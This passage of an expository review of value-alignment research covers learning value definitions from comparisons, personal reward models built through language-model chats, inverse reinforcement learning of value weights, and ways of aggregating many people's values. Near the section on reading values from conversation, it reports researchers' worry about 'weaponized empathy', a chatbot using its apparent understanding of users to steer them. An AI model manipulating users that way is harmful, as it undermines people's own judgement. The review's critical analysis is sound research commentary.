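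High accuracy doesn't show that the true scores were sensible either, and Firefighters contains an apparent example. The researchers write that evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But their formula for the professionalism of an evacuation is 1 − 0.2 × fire level − 0.1 × knowledge, where knowledge is 1 if good and 0 if poor, so it subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter knows the building well. A fire officer comparing two evacuations might have noticed the mistake, but a simulated judge applies the formula as written, so a network that learns the mistake perfectly is scored as perfectly accurate.

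*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, uses easier questions that need only "better", "worse" or "equal" as an answer. The three propositions no longer apply, because "better" doesn't specify how much better. The method partly makes up for this by adding new questions during training about the behaviour the program is currently learning.

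The researchers tried this on a smaller version of Firefighters and on a simulated car that has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumps (comfort). For each value, the table shows how many of the simulated agents' judgements the learned grounding reproduced on comparisons kept out of the initial training data. The researchers' earlier method learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

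| Value | Fixed set of comparisons | New questions during training |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Proximity | 85.8% | 95.1% |
| Achievement | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| Safety | 68.2% | 88.3% |
| Comfort | 62.8% | 74.8% |

The new questions helped with every value, but a quarter of the judgements about comfort were still wrong, even though the judges were programs applying one fixed definition.

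### When people mean different things by a value

So far, each value has had one true meaning for the program to find. But fairness meant balanced give and take in one uHelp community and an equal workload for volunteers in the other.

Suppose that in one week in the app, an older man asks for help six times and offers none, and three volunteers do two tasks each. In another week, everybody offers help at least as often as they ask for it, but one volunteer ends up with nearly all the tasks. The first week is fairer if fairness means an equal workload, and the second if it means reciprocity. If half the judges hold each view and the program averages their answers, it will learn to rate the two weeks as equally fair, which none of the judges believes.

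In their follow-up, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow for such differences in their definitions. Each person $j$ in a society $J$ has a personal grounding, and the program looks for a shared one that fits them all as well as possible. They call the quality of the fit **coherence**. For a value $v$, it is

$$\text{coherence}(v)=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}d_j(v)$$

where $d_j(v)$ is the share of person $j$'s comparisons on that value that the shared grounding gets wrong. The percentages in the table above are coherence scores.

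Because coherence is an average, it can be high even when a grounding represents a minority's views poorly. Suppose 90% of people hold one view of fairness and 10% another, and the two groups disagree on a fifth of all comparisons. A grounding that always matches the majority's view has a coherence of 0.98, but for everyone in the minority it is wrong on a fifth of comparisons.

The researchers expect near-consensus on what a value means in many fields, such as medicine. Their experiments could not test this, because all the simulated agents in each world shared the same true grounding. The reported coherence therefore shows how well the program learned one agreed meaning, but its ability to reconcile several was not tested.

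### Asking one person what they mean

If people really do disagree, a designer can give each of them a personal grounding. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents an early tool for this, which uses a chat with a language model to find out what someone means by a value.

They tried it with "respect" in a simple simulation of apple farming. Four agents live on a six-by-six grid, and each owns a quarter of it as an orchard. The user watches one of them, a blue agent rewarded for picking apples but not for collecting rubbish, and decides whether it behaves respectfully.

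The tool first sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes into clusters and picks a typical episode from each, so that the user sees varied behaviour. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful. The tool then uses a language model to identify features the user may be relying on, such as staying in one's own orchard, and to suggest others to consider, such as picking up rubbish. The user responds and can revise the earlier explanations.

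Next, the model predicts the user's verdict on new episodes and selects the one with the most uncertain prediction for its next question to the user. If the model gives "respectful" a probability of $p_1$ and "disrespectful" a probability of $p_0$, the uncertainty is $1-|p_1-p_0|$. The result is a personal reward model, a language model that takes the whole conversation and a new episode as input and outputs 1 for respectful or 0 for disrespectful.

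Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo used the tool for an average of 16 minutes, then judged the same 50 episodes. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.336 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the conversations, Blair and colleagues found 12 features that people used to judge respect. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set of features.

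Some of these features depend on the order of events. Participants asked whether the agent picked up rubbish before taking an apple, whether it entered an orchard while the owner was away, or whether it was only treating a neighbour as the neighbour had treated it. A method that scores each step separately and adds up the scores cannot capture such judgements unless the description of each step includes the relevant history. The language model reads the whole episode, so it does not have this problem.

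The personal reward models agreed with their users 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Models that used only the explanations people gave before the reflective part of the chat reached 59%. Blair and colleagues credit the nine-point gain to reflection, but several participants said the tool's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and they judged the 50 test episodes after the chat. Part of the gain may therefore come from capturing people's newer opinions. These changes also make it harder to tell whether the tool reveals what someone means by respect or helps to shape it.

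A small neural network trained on 30 of one person's judgements also reached 59%. A single network trained on everyone's judgements, 630 in all, reached only 48%, no better than guessing. The extra data did not help because people were applying different definitions.

In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. They agreed with each other more than the people in the first study did, at 0.460, and pooling worked much better. A shared network reached 77%, close to the 79% of networks trained for each person. When the networks worked from pictures of the scenarios instead of a list of features, the shared network reached 77% and the individual ones 67%. The chat-based models reached 65%, though from only six examples per person.

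*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes the method more formally but reports the same 30 participants and results, so it is not independent confirmation. The participants were young and came from one university. The studies used language models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and current ones might predict people's verdicts better. Nobody trained an agent on the personal reward models, so the studies do not show how an agent would behave if it followed a model that is wrong about a third of the time.

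A verdict of 1 or 0 also contains less information than an alignment function. Two respectful episodes get the same score even if the user finds one far more respectful, so the system cannot measure how much respect it would give up for a faster harvest. If each person defines respect differently, equal weights on it no longer show that two people have the same priorities.

A shared grounding avoids this last problem, and the two studies suggest an easy way to check whether it is realistic. Before pooling any data, designers can ask several people to judge the same few dozen options on a single value and measure how much they agree.

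## Working out how much each value matters to a person

A planner that can score every road for time and fuel still doesn't know how much of one Ana or Ben would give up to save the other. Researchers usually describe this trade-off with a weighted sum. If $A_{v_i}(e)$ is the score of option $e$ on value $v_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight a person gives to that value, the person's overall score for the option is

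$$A(e)=w_1A_{v_1}(e)+w_2A_{v_2}(e)+\dots+w_mA_{v_m}(e)$$

No weight can be negative. A person can be indifferent to fuel use, with a weight of zero, but can't want to waste fuel.

In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' example, the traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability has weights of 2 and 1, and the highway scores higher, at −5.4 against −5.6. Dividing both weights by three, so that they sum to one, would not change any of the traveller's choices.

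Some earlier systems used a strict ranking instead, in which the second value counts only when the options tie on the first. With efficiency ranked first, the same traveller would take the city road, which scores −1.8 on time against the highway's −2.1, however much fuel the highway saved. Under the weighted sum, the highway's advantage of 0.8 on fuel outweighs its disadvantage of 0.3 on time.

### Weights as exchange rates

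Changing the unit of fuel reversed this traveller's choice, and changing the unit of time does the same. If the designer records time in units half as long, every efficiency score doubles.

| Efficiency scores | Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | City road | Highway | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 and −2.1 | 2, 1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | highway |
| −3.6 and −4.2 | 2, 1 | −9.2 | −9.6 | city road |
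| −3.6 and −4.2 | 1, 1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | highway |

To get the traveller's real preference back, the designer has to halve the weight on efficiency, as in the last row.

Weights work like exchange rates. A weight of 2 on time and 1 on fuel means that one unit of time is worth two units of fuel to a traveller. A planner therefore can't get its weights by asking Ana how important efficiency is to her on a scale from 0 to 1. She might say 0.7, but she can't know how many minutes the planner will treat as equal to a litre of petrol.

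In Roadworld, the simulated Shanghai road network, the researchers put the values on similar scales by dividing each penalty by that of the path with the highest penalty. This is a sensible convention, but it ties the weights to one map. If the city added a much longer and slower road, the scaled time penalties of all the other roads would shrink, and the same weights would mean something different.

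### Inferring weights from behaviour

A person's choices reveal the exchange rate without asking them for it. Ben's highway is the better choice for him if 0.8 times his weight on sustainability is more than 0.3 times his weight on efficiency. If the weights sum to one, his weight on efficiency must then be below about 0.73, so it could be 0.7 or 0.1. Further trips with other trade-offs between time and fuel narrow the range.

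To use many trips at once, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues turn to inverse reinforcement learning. The program already has a reward function for each value, so it only has to find the weights that explain a person's behaviour. It goes through these steps:

1. Count how often the person takes each action in each situation.
2. Guess a set of weights and use them to combine the reward functions into one.
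3. Compute the policy of a simulated person who has that combined reward function.
4. Work out how often the simulated person would take each action in each situation.
5. Correct the weights to bring the two sets of counts closer together, and return to step 3.

The simulated person in step 3 doesn't always pick the best action. The probability of each action grows exponentially with the total reward the person can expect after taking it. One odd detour therefore doesn't rule out a set of weights that explains all the other trips. The method's full name is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, because it picks the most random policy that matches the person's average results and so assumes as little as possible about everything else.

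Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the real person's count for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat\mu(s,a)$ the simulated person's count. Because the combined reward is a weighted sum, the correction in step 5 takes a simple form:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\lambda\Big(\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R_{v_i}(s,a)-\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu(s,a)\,R_{v_i}(s,a)\Big)$$

The first sum measures how well the real person does on value $v_i$, the second measures how well the simulated person does, and $\lambda$ sets the step size. If the real person uses less fuel than the simulated one, the weight on sustainability goes up.

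Suppose Ana drives between the same two places ten times and takes the city road on eight of the trips. The program starts with a weight of 0.5 on both efficiency and sustainability. These weights give the city road a score of −1.9 and the highway −1.65, so the simulated Ana takes the city road only 44% of the time. The real Ana averages −1.86 on efficiency, better than the simulation's −1.97, and −1.84 on sustainability, worse than the simulation's −1.55. With a step size of 1, the weight on efficiency rises to 0.61 and the weight on sustainability falls to 0.21, and the simulated Ana takes the city road on half of her trips. Further corrections move the weights in the same direction.

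The new weights no longer sum to one. In this model, the ratio between the weights describes Ana's priorities, and their overall size describes how consistently she follows them. A program that uses only the priorities can rescale the weights at the end so that they sum to one.

### How well the method recovers known weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose weights they had set themselves. In Firefighters, six agents ranged from one that cared only about proximity (saving lives above all else) to one that cared only about professionalism. When the program had the true scores for each action, it found all the weights to three decimal places. When it used the scores it had learned from comparisons, no weight was off by more than 0.002. The resulting value systems ranked more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs of trajectories correctly.

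The weights made a moderate difference to what the agents did. From one extreme weighting to the other, the average professionalism score over a run of up to 50 actions rose from 4.25 to 4.91, while the average proximity score fell from 3.50 to 2.92.

These results show what the method can do with perfect information. The researchers computed the visit counts directly from each agent's true policy rather than from a sample of its behaviour. This is like watching someone for an unlimited time. A real driver might supply a few dozen trips, so the counts would depend a good deal on chance. The agents also chose exactly as the method assumes people choose, which no person does.

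In Roadworld, the program found a policy for each of ten drivers that took the same routes as the driver from every starting point, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. The table shows four of the drivers.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of trajectories ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
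| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The second driver doesn't care about fuel at all, but the program gave sustainability 15% of the weight.

### When different weights explain the same behaviour

The researchers put this down to correlation between the values. In Roadworld, cars use less fuel on fast roads, so a road that scores well on efficiency usually scores well on sustainability too. Imagine that the correlation were perfect and every stretch of road had equal penalties for fuel and time. The two terms in the weighted sum would then merge:

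$$w_{\text{fuel}}R+w_{\text{time}}R=(w_{\text{fuel}}+w_{\text{time}})R$$

Only the sum of the two weights would affect anyone's choices. A driver with weights of 0 and 0.67 would make the same choices as one with 0.67 and 0, so no one could tell them apart by observing their trips, however many there were. Statisticians call such weights **unidentifiable**.

The real correlation is weaker, but it still leaves little evidence for working out a driver's weights. The driver who ignores fuel and the one who weighs all three values equally had the same average penalties to two decimal places: 6.80 for fuel, 8.99 for discomfort and 4.82 for time. Once the visit counts match, the program stops correcting the weights, so its answer can depend on the weights it started with.

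The problem didn't arise in Firefighters, partly because its two values often conflict, and probably also because its agents act partly at random. Any change in the weights slightly changes the probability of each action, so small differences in weights show up in how often the agents take each action. A Roadworld driver, by contrast, always takes the best route, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change which route is best.

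None of this matters if the planner only has to copy the driver's habits on the same map. It matters when a new option is better on one value and worse on another. Suppose the city opens a road that is just as comfortable as the driver's usual one, takes one more unit of time and saves four units of fuel. The driver who ignores fuel would stay on the old road. With the learned weights, the fuel saving is worth 4 × 0.148 = 0.59 and the lost time only 0.45, so the planner picks the new road.

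Wrong weights also undermine the expected benefits of an explicit model. The planner's explanations to this driver would cite a concern for the environment that she doesn't have. Anyone comparing her weights with another driver's could see a difference in priorities that doesn't exist, or miss one that does.

A designer who suspects the problem can look for trips on which the faster road burns more fuel, or ask people directly what they would choose in such cases. More trips of the usual kind won't help. There may also be no single right set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a driver who generally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas, and they leave context-dependent weights for later work.

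### Combining choices with stated reasons

Another way to separate values that lead to the same choice is to ask people why they made it. Someone who puts solar panels on the roof may care about the climate, the electricity bill, both or neither. In work on participatory systems, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues estimate people's priorities from both their choices and their explanations.

They reused data from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Its 1,376 participants had each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them had explained at least one choice in writing. Four annotators had already marked the values in these explanations. The researchers kept the five most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

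Their method starts from a table that shows which values are relevant to which options. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations for that option mention it. The table below applies this to a participant who divides the points as in the top row. Each value's total is the sum of the points given to the options it is relevant to.

| Value | Municipality leads (10) | Residents do it (20) | Market decides (30) | A few large sites (20) | Energy storage (0) | Major supplier (20) | Total |
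|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so a ranking based on choices alone gives it 100 points and puts it first for every participant, however they divide their points. For this person, cooperation comes second.

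The method uses the participant's explanations to correct this. Suppose the participant justifies the points for large sites and for becoming a major supplier only by the effect on the landscape. The method then treats the values it had ranked above nature as not being this person's reasons for those two options, and changes the 1s linking them to 0s. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation both drop to 60, so nature and landscape now comes first with 70.

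The method handles two conflicting explanations similarly. If someone supports one option for the sake of leadership and another for self-determination, the method keeps each value's 1 for the option where the person mentioned that value and removes it for the other. It also uses explanations to break any remaining ties.

Liscio and colleagues defend this preference for explanations with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. If a value influenced a choice, it should therefore appear in the explanation. But people who write one sentence in an online survey may give the first reason that comes to mind, or the one that sounds best, and the method treats everything they leave out as irrelevant to that choice.

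To test the estimates, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (45%). On those 122, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Counting how often each value appeared in a person's explanations did almost as well, so most of the improvement comes from reading the explanations and little from combining them with the points.

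The comparison also favoured methods that use explanations, because the evaluators had read those explanations too. Nobody asked the participants whether the estimates were right.

### Asking follow-up questions

When a participant's points and explanations suggest different priorities, either the software has misread the text or the participant is inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose asking the participant which it is. The participant can correct the software if it made a mistake. Otherwise, they can reconsider and either change the points or add another reason.

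Since people will only answer so many questions, the system has to choose whom to ask. It makes one ranking of values from each person's choices and another from their explanations, using a language model to recognise the values in the text. It then measures the distance between the two rankings. For each pair of values, it adds 2 if the rankings put the pair in opposite orders and 1 if only one ranking has a tie, so the maximum with five values is 20. The system questions the participants with the largest distance first. With the annotators' labels, the average distance was 8, so people's choices and explanations often disagreed.

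The researchers tested this in a simulation, using the annotators' stored labels in place of participants' answers. In each round, the system picked 39 more people and retrained the language model on their corrected labels. The resulting rankings for other participants were no better than when the system picked people at random. One likely reason is that the system tended to pick people who had written very little. Their explanations left most values tied, which produced a large distance but gave the language model little to learn from.

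The simulation tested only the correction of misread texts. Researchers would need live participants to study the more interesting case, in which people discover that their choices and reasons conflict and have to decide which to keep.

### Reading values from casual conversation

Chatbots already collect more of people's own words than consultations do. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) investigated whether a language model can work out what matters to people from small talk. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' networks, chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on subjects from rodeos to burnout.

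The participants also completed a 57-question survey based on a later version of Schwartz's theory, which divides his ten values into 19 narrower ones. Each question described a person, and participants rated how much that person was like them, from 1 to 6. A language model then answered the same questions for each participant, using only the chats.

The model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. The correlation between the model's value scores and the person's was about 0.58.

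Accuracy varied widely between values. The last column of the table shows agreement beyond chance, with partial credit for near misses. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
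| Stability of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Close guesses can be misleading, as the results for independent thought show. The model was within a point of participants' ratings three-quarters of the time, but its guesses were almost no help in identifying which participants cared more about independent thought than others. This is likely because nearly everyone in this group rated it highly, so a high guess was usually close.

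Several mistakes came from assuming that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man rated a secure and stable country at 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Another participant rated being wealthy at 5, but the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Overall, the model overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

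Twenty participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, and 15 preferred the one based on their own survey answers. The other five preferred the model's chart, some for reasons that show the survey is an imperfect standard too. One woman realised that she had misread survey questions that the model had interpreted correctly, and another thought that Korean respondents like her tend to pick the middle of a scale.

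The model was better at sounding like the participants. They chose questions such as "What does love mean to you?", and the model answered as if it were them. They then rated how much each answer was like them. Answers based on the chats scored 4.83 out of 6, compared with 4.62 for answers based on the survey and 2.27 for answers meant to express the opposite views.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles. Yun and colleagues were most concerned about how persuasive the model's explanations were. The man whose interest in a stable society the model had missed gave in after reading its reasoning: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of people to steer them.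 They suggest that such systems show the evidence for and against each conclusion.

The later paper *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) partly addresses the problem that a conversation may contain no evidence about a value. It used a language model to rate Schwartz's ten values in 79 real chat histories, which 18 people had exported from messaging apps, and let the model answer "no data" when there was no evidence. In pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up. The average ratings also gave more weight to conversations that revealed more.

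The researchers made a separate profile for each relationship, because people show different priorities to a parent, a friend and a colleague. Before seeing their results, participants said whether they showed more of a given value to one contact than to another. When neutral answers were excluded, participants agreed with the model about which contact saw more of the value in 71.2% of cases. The questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so accuracy on smaller ones may well be lower. Yun's participants were talking to Day, a single new acquaintance, and might have shown quite different priorities in messages to their families.

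Neither study produces weights that a route planner could use. A rating of 5 for security and 4 for stimulation doesn't show how much danger someone would accept for a more exciting road. The system still needs the person's choices between real options to learn that, though a profile could help it decide which choices to ask about.

Measuring people's values can also change what they report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants read dilemmas from real people seeking advice, wrote their own recommendations, and filled in equivalent versions of Schwartz's survey in three phases. Interacting with a language model temporarily shifted their reported priorities towards values that serve a person's own interests, such as achievement and stimulation. A chatbot that infers its user's priorities during a conversation may therefore infer priorities that it has partly shaped.

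## Representing many people: one agreement or several groups

A route planner that represents how Ana and Ben each weigh time against fuel can give them different routes. Other systems have to make one choice for many people, such as an energy policy for a municipality. Researchers call combining many value systems into a common one **value system aggregation**.

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, illustrate the problem with four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. They care about power (being able to decide where to go and when), tradition and safety. Each friend rates both options on each value from 1 to 7 and gives each value a weight. The last two columns show the weighted totals.

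| Friend | Private car (power, tradition, safety) | Car sharing (same order) | Weights (same order) | Private car | Car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of ratings and weights | 4, 3, 3.5 | 4, 5, 4 | 0.35, 0.275, 0.375 | 3.54 | 4.28 |

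The friends have no shared grounding. Friend 2 finds car sharing traditional because he is used to carpooling, and safer because he doesn't think he drives well.

The obvious compromise is to average the ratings and the weights, as in the bottom row. Car sharing then wins by 4.28 to 3.54. Three of the friends already preferred it, but the result goes against Friend 1, who rates the private car 7 and car sharing 1.

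Averaging ratings and weights separately can even favour an option that everyone ranks lower. Suppose two people both prefer the train to the bus. One gives comfort a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1. She rates the train 7 for comfort and 1 for safety, and the bus 5 and 7, so the train wins by 6.4 to 5.2. The other gives safety 0.9 and comfort 0.1. He rates the train 1 for comfort and 7 for safety, and the bus 7 and 5, which produces the same totals. On average, both weights are 0.5, the train scores 4 on each value and the bus scores 6, so the consensus choice is the bus.

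This happens because the averages lose the connection between what each person cares about and how they rate the options. Averaging everyone's final totals would avoid the problem, but the system would then have no shared ratings and weights to explain its choice.

### Favouring the total or the worst-off person

An average is only one possible compromise. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the consensus that lies closest to everyone's value systems, and let the decision-maker choose how to measure closeness. If $R_i[j]$ is person $i$'s judgement of item $j$, $R_S[j]$ is the consensus judgement and $w_i$ is the person's influence, they minimise

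$$U_p=\Big[\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,\big|R_i[j]-R_S[j]\big|^p\Big]^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, this is the total disagreement, and the researchers call the result utilitarian. With $p=2$, the best consensus is the ordinary average. Larger values of $p$ give more weight to big disagreements, until at $p=\infty$ only the biggest one matters. The researchers call that result egalitarian because it does as much as possible for the worst-off person.

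The four friends rate the safety of the private car 7, 3, 3 and 1, which gives:

| $p$ | Consensus rating | Total disagreement | Biggest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| ∞ | 4 | 8 | 3 |

At $p=1$ the consensus is the middle rating, so it would still be 3 if Friend 1 had said 4 instead of 7. At $p=\infty$ it is halfway between the highest and lowest ratings. For these friends, that makes all six consensus ratings 4, so the two options tie whatever the weights.

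Lera-Leri and colleagues got similar results from real data. They used the value systems of 795 participants in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, including each person's table of ones and zeros showing which values were relevant to which policy options. At $p=\infty$, every entry in the consensus table was 0.5, because at least one person had a 1 there and another had a 0. At $p=1$, every entry was 0, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the participants.

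Only the average kept useful information. For example, it showed that 45% of participants connected leadership with the option in which the municipality takes the lead, and 40% connected self-determination with residents generating their own energy.

Protecting the worst-off person also raised the average disagreement much more for the tables than for the rankings of the five values. For the rankings, moving from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ cut the biggest disagreement from three places to two and raised the average by only 8%. For the tables, it halved the biggest disagreement but multiplied the average by seven.

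The other data, from a large survey called the European Values Study, cover 34 countries. Each country's weight on religiosity is the share of its people who consider religion important, and the rest of the weight goes to permissiveness. When all countries have equal influence, the consensus weight on religiosity is 0.504 at $p=1$ and 0.58 at $p=\infty$. The 0.58 is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22, so the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

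If influence depends on population, the weight on religiosity at $p=1$ falls to 0.444, and permissiveness gets the larger weight. At $p=\infty$ the weight on religiosity stays at 0.58, because influence drops out of the formula. Someone has to choose $p$ and each country's influence, and here those choices determine which value the result ranks first for Europe.

### The voting rule inside pooled comparisons

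A developer who trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons also aggregates their values, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule this amounts to. They proved that the fitted scores rank the options by their **Borda count**, a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

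$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

Take the 100 travellers again, 60 of whom prefer the city road, like Ana, and 40 the highway, like Ben. With only two routes, the majority's choice gets the higher score. Now add a slow country road. The 60 rank it last, while the 40 put it between the highway and the city road. Leaving out each route's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order, gives:

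| Route | Wins against city road | Wins against highway | Wins against country road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City road | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Highway | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Country road | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The highway now comes first, with a best-fitting Bradley–Terry score about 0.3 above the city road's. The result changed because of a road that nobody ranks first. No traveller has changed their mind about the highway and the city road, and 60 still prefer the city road.

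The 60 could get their way by lying. If they all claimed to like the highway least, its average would fall to 40% and the city road would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who supply comparisons for RLHF can have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

Pooled comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 of every 100 students lose one point of benefit from seeing this information, and the other 20 gain 50 points. Showing it gives an average benefit of 9.2 points per student, but 80% of the comparisons favor omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

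More data would not help. The researchers prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average benefits from such comparisons. But the Borda order matches the order of average benefits when people differ only by random noise of the same kind for every option. The researchers add that giving less weight to strong preferences can be an advantage, since it stops a small group with extreme views from dominating.

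Their partial remedy is a model that gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score. They tried it on chatbot data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Differences between the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on each kind separately, but only 53% when they trained it on the combined data. A developer can therefore detect that people are judging by different standards, even without a record of which standard each person used.

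Detecting disagreement does not settle whose preferences to follow. According to the review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), even finding the single policy with the highest average reward may require knowing what type of person gave each answer, and datasets often don't record this.

### Agreements that people can refuse

Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest finding communities with similar value systems and computing a consensus for each. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues have developed a method that forms such groups and their agreements at the same time. Each person sets two limits: how far the agreed ratings may be from their own, and how far the agreed weights may be. A program representing each person then goes through these steps:

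1. Link up with everyone whose ratings and weights are close enough for both people's limits.
2. Move a little towards the positions of linked people, and a little back towards the person's original position.
3. Check the distances again, dropping links that have become too long and adding new ones.
4. Repeat with a weaker and weaker pull towards the original position, until linked people agree.

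People who are connected, directly or through others, end up in the same group. The programs exchange positions only with one another, so the method is decentralised and no central server has to store everybody's values.

Suppose all four friends set a distance limit of 7 for ratings and 0.5 for weights. The distance between two people's ratings is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Friend 3 is 6.6 from Friend 2 and 4.7 from Friend 4, so those three form a group and share cars. Friend 1 is 8.1 from his nearest neighbour, so he stays on his own and takes the private car.

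Within a group, the agreement minimises the members' total loss. Changing a person's rating by $d$ on a value with weight $\omega$ gives that person a loss of $d^2/(1-\omega)^2$, so the same change produces a larger loss on values the person cares about more. For example, Friends 2 and 3 both rate the private car's safety 3, but Friend 2 gives safety a weight of 0.6 and Friend 3 a weight of 0.3. A one-point change gives Friend 2 a loss of 6.25 and Friend 3 a loss of only 2.04. If all four friends had to agree, they would settle on a safety rating of about 3.05. The plain average is higher, at 3.5, because it counts Friend 1's rating of 7 as much as the others, even though Friend 1 cares least about safety.

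People can end up conceding more than their limits allow, because in step 3 the programs compare people's current positions with one another and do not check how far each person has moved from the start. Suppose five people rate an option 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and nobody wants to concede more than 1.5 points. Each person is within one point of a neighbour, so all five can link up in a chain and settle on 3. The people at the two ends have then conceded two points each, which is more than they wanted to.

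The researchers tested the method on the energy consultation, this time with 876 participants, and on 36 countries in the European Values Study. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would concede, so the researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on the distances between all pairs of people or countries.

| Share of distances below the limit | Groups in the energy data | Groups in the European data |
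|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 | 11 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | not tested |

The researchers consider eight groups the best trade-off for the energy data. The groups want quite different policies. One ranks becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranks it last.

In both datasets, people lost less under several agreements than under Lera-Leri's single consensus. This is unsurprising because smaller groups can fit their members better, and if each of the 876 people had their own group, nobody would lose anything. The researchers also measured losses with the formula their method minimises.

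The two European groups look plausible. One is mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mainly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. But the paper reports that the more religious group views divorce and same-sex couples as parents more favourably. The labels are probably the wrong way round. In the figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues took from the same survey, Georgia, the most religious country they list, rates both negatively, while Denmark, one of the least religious, rates both positively.

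### Learning groups from people's choices

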